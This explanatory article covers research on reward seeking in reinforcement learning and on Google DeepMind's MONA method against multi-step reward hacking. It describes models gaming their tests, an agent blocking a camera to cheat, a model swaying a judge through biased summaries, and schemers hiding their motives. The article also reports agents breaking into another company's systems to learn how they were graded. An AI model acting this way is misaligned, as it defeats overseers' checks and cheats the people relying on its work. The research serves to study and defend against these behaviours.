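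The example is a good argument that some tasks require an agent to treat a score as evidence about its goal. Extending the argument from new games to every other task means predicting how that habit will generalise, and the CoinRun results suggest that habits can generalise in unexpected ways. Cohen regards goal misgeneralisation as a failure to keep an open mind. In his view, a more capable agent would test whether the coin or the end of the level brings reward and adjust at once. But it could do this only if it still received rewards after training.

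People mostly don't arrange their lives to maximise the brain's reward signals, and the two sides also draw different lessons from this. Turner takes it as evidence that reinforcement learning needn't produce reward seekers. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they also have innate drives they didn't learn from past reward, such as sexual attraction. He adds that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has not yet adapted people to sperm banks, whereas a training program with a model of the world could simulate such situations and test a policy on them before they arise.

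### How the design changes the answer

The two arguments bear differently on different kinds of system:

| Design | If Turner is right | If Cohen and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for actions with a high learned Q | It pursues what came before reward in training | It may tamper if it keeps learning and plans far ahead |
| Acts through a policy network, with no critic at run time | It repeats and extends habits that earned reward | It has no reason to test explanations of reward unless it can learn within a task |
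| Language model that can reason about its grading | Its goal depends on which reasons for acting training strengthened | It can suspect from the start that the grade is what counts |

A system that searches uses its learned Q to choose between plans before it receives any reward for the one it picks. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they judge the plan by their present values, which haven't yet changed. The same mechanism can also preserve a bad goal. If the agent plans to copy itself to other computers or edit its own reward function, a low reward afterwards comes too late to prevent it. The system might also try tampering simply because its learned Q overestimates the value of doing so.

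Turner's account best fits a policy network whose weights no longer change. Such a network can't learn from a new reward, but one with a memory may still work out during a task what raises its score. The agent in Cohen's video games would need this ability.

### Language models that know about grading

Turner's first assumption is less secure for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he first made the argument, and that RLHF may well strengthen thoughts about reward. He still thinks the question is empirical.

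*The behavioral selection model* treats a motive as a pattern in the model's decisions, which gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. Several kinds of motive could do equally well in training:

- A reward-seeker chooses actions that it expects to score highly.
- A schemer wants something further off, such as power after release, and scores well in order to get there.
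- A mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in chats, may add up to the same score.

All three could produce the same transcripts in training and behave very differently afterwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning about means, but it finds related goals plausible for the same reasons. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that training on many kinds of task may favour general reward-seeking, because a habit of reasoning about reward can help with all of them. But *The behavioral selection model* notes that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. This supports Turner's point about exploration.

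There is some evidence that agents try to find out how they are graded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. The report found that the agents' most common reason for taking part was to learn how their task was scored. This is consistent with seeking reward in general, but also with wanting only to pass this particular test.

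Developers can try to tell the possible motives apart by credibly offering a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that its developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that seeks influence after release should refuse, to hide its motive. A well-behaved model should also refuse, so a refusal is hard to interpret.

A November 2025 Anthropic study on reward hacking in production training produced a model that, according to *The behavioral selection model*, cared about reward hacking when coding but behaved well in chats. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have missed the problem.

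One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to change the model's instructions instead of the reward. If the instructions forbid exploiting a faulty test but exploiting it earns more reward, training weakens the model's motive to follow instructions. Saying that the exploit is acceptable removes this conflict, so the motive is more likely to survive training. The model can still exploit the test, but the technique is meant to keep it from also learning to disobey instructions.

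The behaviour that training selects for may also not fully predict what a model ends up pursuing, because the model's motives might change when it reflects on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original account leaves out such changes.

### Does reward design need its own field?

Byrnes accepts that an agent's goal can differ from its reward, but thinks the choice of reward still matters enormously. His example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* is a program that becomes very good at winning a board game when trained with +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and very good at losing when the signs are swapped. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

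He is concerned with future agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, as he thinks people do, rather than from text. He argues that nobody knows a reward that would make a powerful agent of this kind care about people. A penalty for lying, for example, applies only when the program detects a lie, so the agent may learn to lie more carefully to avoid getting caught.

Designers of today's agents can usually correct such a mistake by watching the agent and adjusting the reward. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can hide its behaviour or do something irreversible. He suggests studying the human brain, whose innate drives lead at least some people to feel compassion and follow norms even when nobody is watching.

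Readers questioned several parts of this case. Byrnes had contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took 15 years and billions of dollars to develop. One reader answered that evolution and years of everyday experience prepare people for driving, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities, so better reward functions probably explain little of the difference. This objection weakens the case for expecting brain-like agents, but it doesn't affect the problem with the penalty for lying. Another reader asked why neuroscientists think the brain uses reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes replied that the claim is controversial, and that much of the controversy is about how broadly to define "reinforcement learning."

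In a related discussion, a reader recommended proposals for rewards that would let people shut an agent down or monitor it. These proposals work only if the agent maximises its reward, which means Turner would have to be wrong about such agents. Byrnes answered that writing a goal perfectly in code would still leave the risk of goal misgeneralisation. He also asked why designers who could write such a goal wouldn't give it directly to the part of the system that plans, and do without reinforcement learning.

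Another reader thought Byrnes's complaint also applies to language models. Pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning selects among them, so the model's safety may depend largely on the choice of reward. But this reader said most research examines how the few existing methods work instead of testing what different reward functions do.

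## Can an overseer's judgement of the future replace a learned long-run value?

A designer who can't write a reward that is safe to maximise over many steps can instead train the agent to optimise one step at a time, while an overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each action will be for the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

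Farquhar and colleagues target multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through several actions that would not have earned it separately. For example, it might first disable a sensor and then do what the sensor was meant to detect. Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works even when designers don't notice the hacking.

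### Where the foresight comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

With MONA, it learns to choose the action that maximises

r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

The reward for the current step is the same in both, but approval replaces the learned future value. That value, V, reflects rewards the agent later received, whereas approval is the overseer's prediction, made without seeing what the action leads to. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward".

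In the corridor example, walking at A is worth 8.1 because 10 points lie at C. An overseer who knows this gives walking an approval of 8.1, and the agent walks. If the overseer thinks the corridor is empty and gives an approval of 0, the agent takes the 1 point at A. It may sometimes wander to C and collect the 10 points, but that reward changes only what it does at C, so the designer loses a good plan. But if the 10 points came from a faulty counter that nobody knew about, the same restriction would keep the agent from learning to seek those points out.

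The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert always takes the point at A out of habit, but would walk on and collect the 10 points if placed at B. If approval equals the discounted value of the next state for this expert, walking to B gets an approval of 8.1, so the agent walks, while the expert earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with this kind of approval earns at least as much reward as the expert, and that it acts optimally when the approval comes from the best policy's value function. Both results assume that training finds the best action for each step.

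To train a neural network with myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the program cuts each attempt into single-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to the reward and runs a standard policy-gradient update. In an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), Lindner describes RLHF as more or less MONA already, because it usually optimises one answer at a time. MONA matters more for agents. A developer would let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

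### What the agent can still gain

The paper's incentive theorem uses a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from the action through the state it produces and all later states to their rewards. The agent can therefore gain by influencing any of those states or rewards.

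With MONA, an action still affects later states, but the rewards in those states don't count towards the action's score. According to the theorem, the agent has a control incentive only over the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. It gains nothing by making the overseer easier to fool next week, but it can gain by fooling the overseer now, for instance with a persuasive but false account of why an action will help.

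The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained system may pursue something else. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent could reason about its own goals and choose a single step that commits its later selves to those goals. Training wouldn't reward that choice, but might produce such an agent by accident.

### A model that writes its own tests

The paper's first experiment imitates a situation in which developers can't check an agent's work without the agent's help. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. The code's reward is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. A frozen copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but has no instructions to check how much of the problem they cover. This score has a tenth of the weight of the code's reward.

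Suppose a varied set of tests scores 1 and the code passes 60% of them. Leaving aside the length penalty, the attempt earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If ten copies of an easy test score 0.8 and the code passes them all, the attempt earns 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.08. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they raise the reward for the next step. MONA favours the varied tests because it rewards tests by their own score.

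Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent simply called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more training reward, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

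Both methods scored each step in the same way, and differed only in whether the code's reward also affected the test-writing. The same difference separates MONA from most process supervision, which rewards individual steps but still trains the agent to maximise the sum of the rewards.

Filan objects that an easy test can be perfectly correct, so it is not obvious why MONA would discourage it. Lindner replies that the model judging the tests probably also gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, as a person might. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment shows that a vague preference for good work is enough when nothing rewards the opposite, but not that MONA would work without that preference. The researchers had also told the model being trained to act as a "bad programmer", since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

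### A camera that the agent can block

The other main experiment allows longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designer wants one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 points for the first and 1.75 for the second.

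The overseer's approval equalled the expected reward from the next state under a policy that pushes in one box and stops. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval because it doesn't help a policy that stops after one box.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first in the layouts where doing so took the fewest steps.

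They then added random errors to the approval. A very short-sighted agent now often failed at the task, but a longer horizon helped because the agent could then take the reward for the box into account itself. The horizon at which cheating began hardly changed, since it depends mainly on how many steps the trick takes. Noise therefore narrowed the safe range by raising its lower end. Lindner told Filan that the range still ran from roughly 5 to 15 steps, and that noise had done much less harm than he expected.

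Random errors are a mild test, as Lindner acknowledges, because they are unlikely to favour every step of a long trick. An overseer who consistently overrated the first steps could do more damage. The agent cheated less with no approval than with very noisy approval, but without approval it needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

The researchers also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data they released:

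| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a network that already cheated every time, and the training made it stop. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

### Why the agent doesn't collect approval for ever

Approval is an estimate of future value, and using such an estimate as a reward was the mistake that trapped the agent in the middle state of the three-state example. MONA also uses approval as a reward, but it avoids the trap because it does not add up approvals over time.

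The middle state had a reward of −1 and a value of 18.6, and the goal had a value of 19.8. If the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state, staying in the middle scores −1 + 18.6 = 17.6 and moving on scores −1 + 19.8 = 18.8, so the agent moves on. It could score 17.6 at every later step by staying, but those later scores don't count in the present choice. If training maximised the long-run average of the same scores, the agent would stay in the middle, as before.

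This protection is complete only with a horizon of one step. For longer horizons, the paper gives a formula that adds up the ordinary rewards and counts approval once, at the end. But the grid program, as the paper describes it, adds approval to the reward at every step, and so does Heath's version of the objective. If approval counts at every step, an agent that optimises over several steps can again gain by staying where approval is high, at least until its horizon ends.

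### When approval depends on outcomes

A third experiment in the paper shows the danger of letting an overseer see what an action leads to before judging it, though this might seem likely to improve the judgement. A language model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The model earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

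With ordinary training, the agent exceeded this limit by describing the same facts more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA came close to 0.4, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality. The researchers then had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. Training was still short-sighted, but the approval now depended on the outcome, and the agent again learned to sway the frozen model by hinting at nationality through its tone.

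Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on how good a plan seems, not on what happens when someone carries it out. They list six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rejects plans that they can't follow |
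| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may expect a high reward without saying that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| Uses the real outcome | Is the same as ordinary training |

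Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the right choice. This conflicts with the case for hindsight feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's advice after seeing simulated results. They reply that hindsight helps prevent flattery, which takes only one step, but brings back the incentive for schemes that take several steps. They would rather keep relying on foresight and find other remedies for flattery.

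### Overseers who misjudge the future

The outcome an overseer imagines can also influence their approval. Filan takes an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well and approves. But the overseer hasn't realised that the book would sell because it is effective propaganda for AI.

The danger is that an overseer foresees the attractive result but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who foresaw nothing unusual would have no special reason to approve the paragraph, and one who foresaw the whole scheme would reject it. Lindner thinks people rarely predict a result this well while missing what is wrong with how the agent would get it, but agrees that a prediction market might do so.

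Filan's harder case is an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the company or program will probably meet the target, but can't foresee how. Lindner accepts that approving this plan amounts to approving whatever achieves the target, and says that the team has no general answer. But he argues that training is unlikely to find such schemes, because their first steps usually look odd and earn less approval than ordinary work.

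A reader of the blog post worried that an agent trained only on approval would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. One of the researchers replied that if the agent were booking a restaurant, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The agent would be inefficient but still useful. The researcher also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

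### Good plans that the overseer can't follow

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move with MONA, because no overseer would have predicted its value. There is no need to give up such moves in Go, because the reward for winning is exactly right. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that nobody understands could be brilliant or could exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

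Filan thinks the example overstates the drawback. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, although they weren't sure it was best. Other moves invented by Go programs look bad at first but make sense after about ten moves of play, in a game of around 200. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's value function and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur, which would quantify a trade-off that is otherwise mostly guesswork.

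Lindner is optimistic because judging is often easier than inventing. He can recognise a great research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of, so he expects an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is. This argument is weakest for work whose value shows only after years, since a judge has little evidence of that value beforehand.

### How long should a step be?

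MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed each test's input and returned the expected output. The length penalty, rather than MONA, discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect, because one step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead people or reach unfamiliar situations.

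The designer decides what counts as a single step. GLM-5.2 sometimes passed its coding tests by fetching the reference solution. If a step covers the whole attempt, MONA is the same as ordinary training, and fetching the solution earns full reward. If each command is a step, fetching the solution earns only the approval the overseer gives it.

The paper recommends the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. For a far more capable system, that limit might be very short, and nobody knows how short. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe. But a designer who doesn't know what trick to expect can't use the trick's length to calculate the limit.

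A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. In an example from the paper, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends up with 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends up with −91. If it looks three steps ahead, it picks the first path again. By the same kind of luck, a short-sighted agent could begin a multi-step reward hack if the first steps happened to earn a high reward on their own. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that MONA prevents such hacks.

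### Advice for current systems and later work

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, so better monitoring was the option that needed fewer resources. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because it favours the failures the monitor misses.

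One of the researchers also remarked in the discussion of the blog post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, which is harder to claim now. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks that required tools. R1-Zero, the one trained with reinforcement learning to reason, cheated substantially more often. This weakens part of the case for waiting, though developers may still be able to catch most of the cheating.

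Wang and colleagues list MONA among the remedies for deception by agents, but having humans approve every step is expensive. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, nearly all the work it covers on rewarding individual steps is meant to avoid human labels. Some of these rewards may serve as approval, but Farquhar and colleagues rule out any that a program computes backwards from the final result.

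Heath tested whether learned models could replace the ideal overseer in the camera task. One model predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference between the two served as approval. This makes MONA less appealing, because someone must already know what the cheating looks like. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did what the designer wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer.

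Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera.
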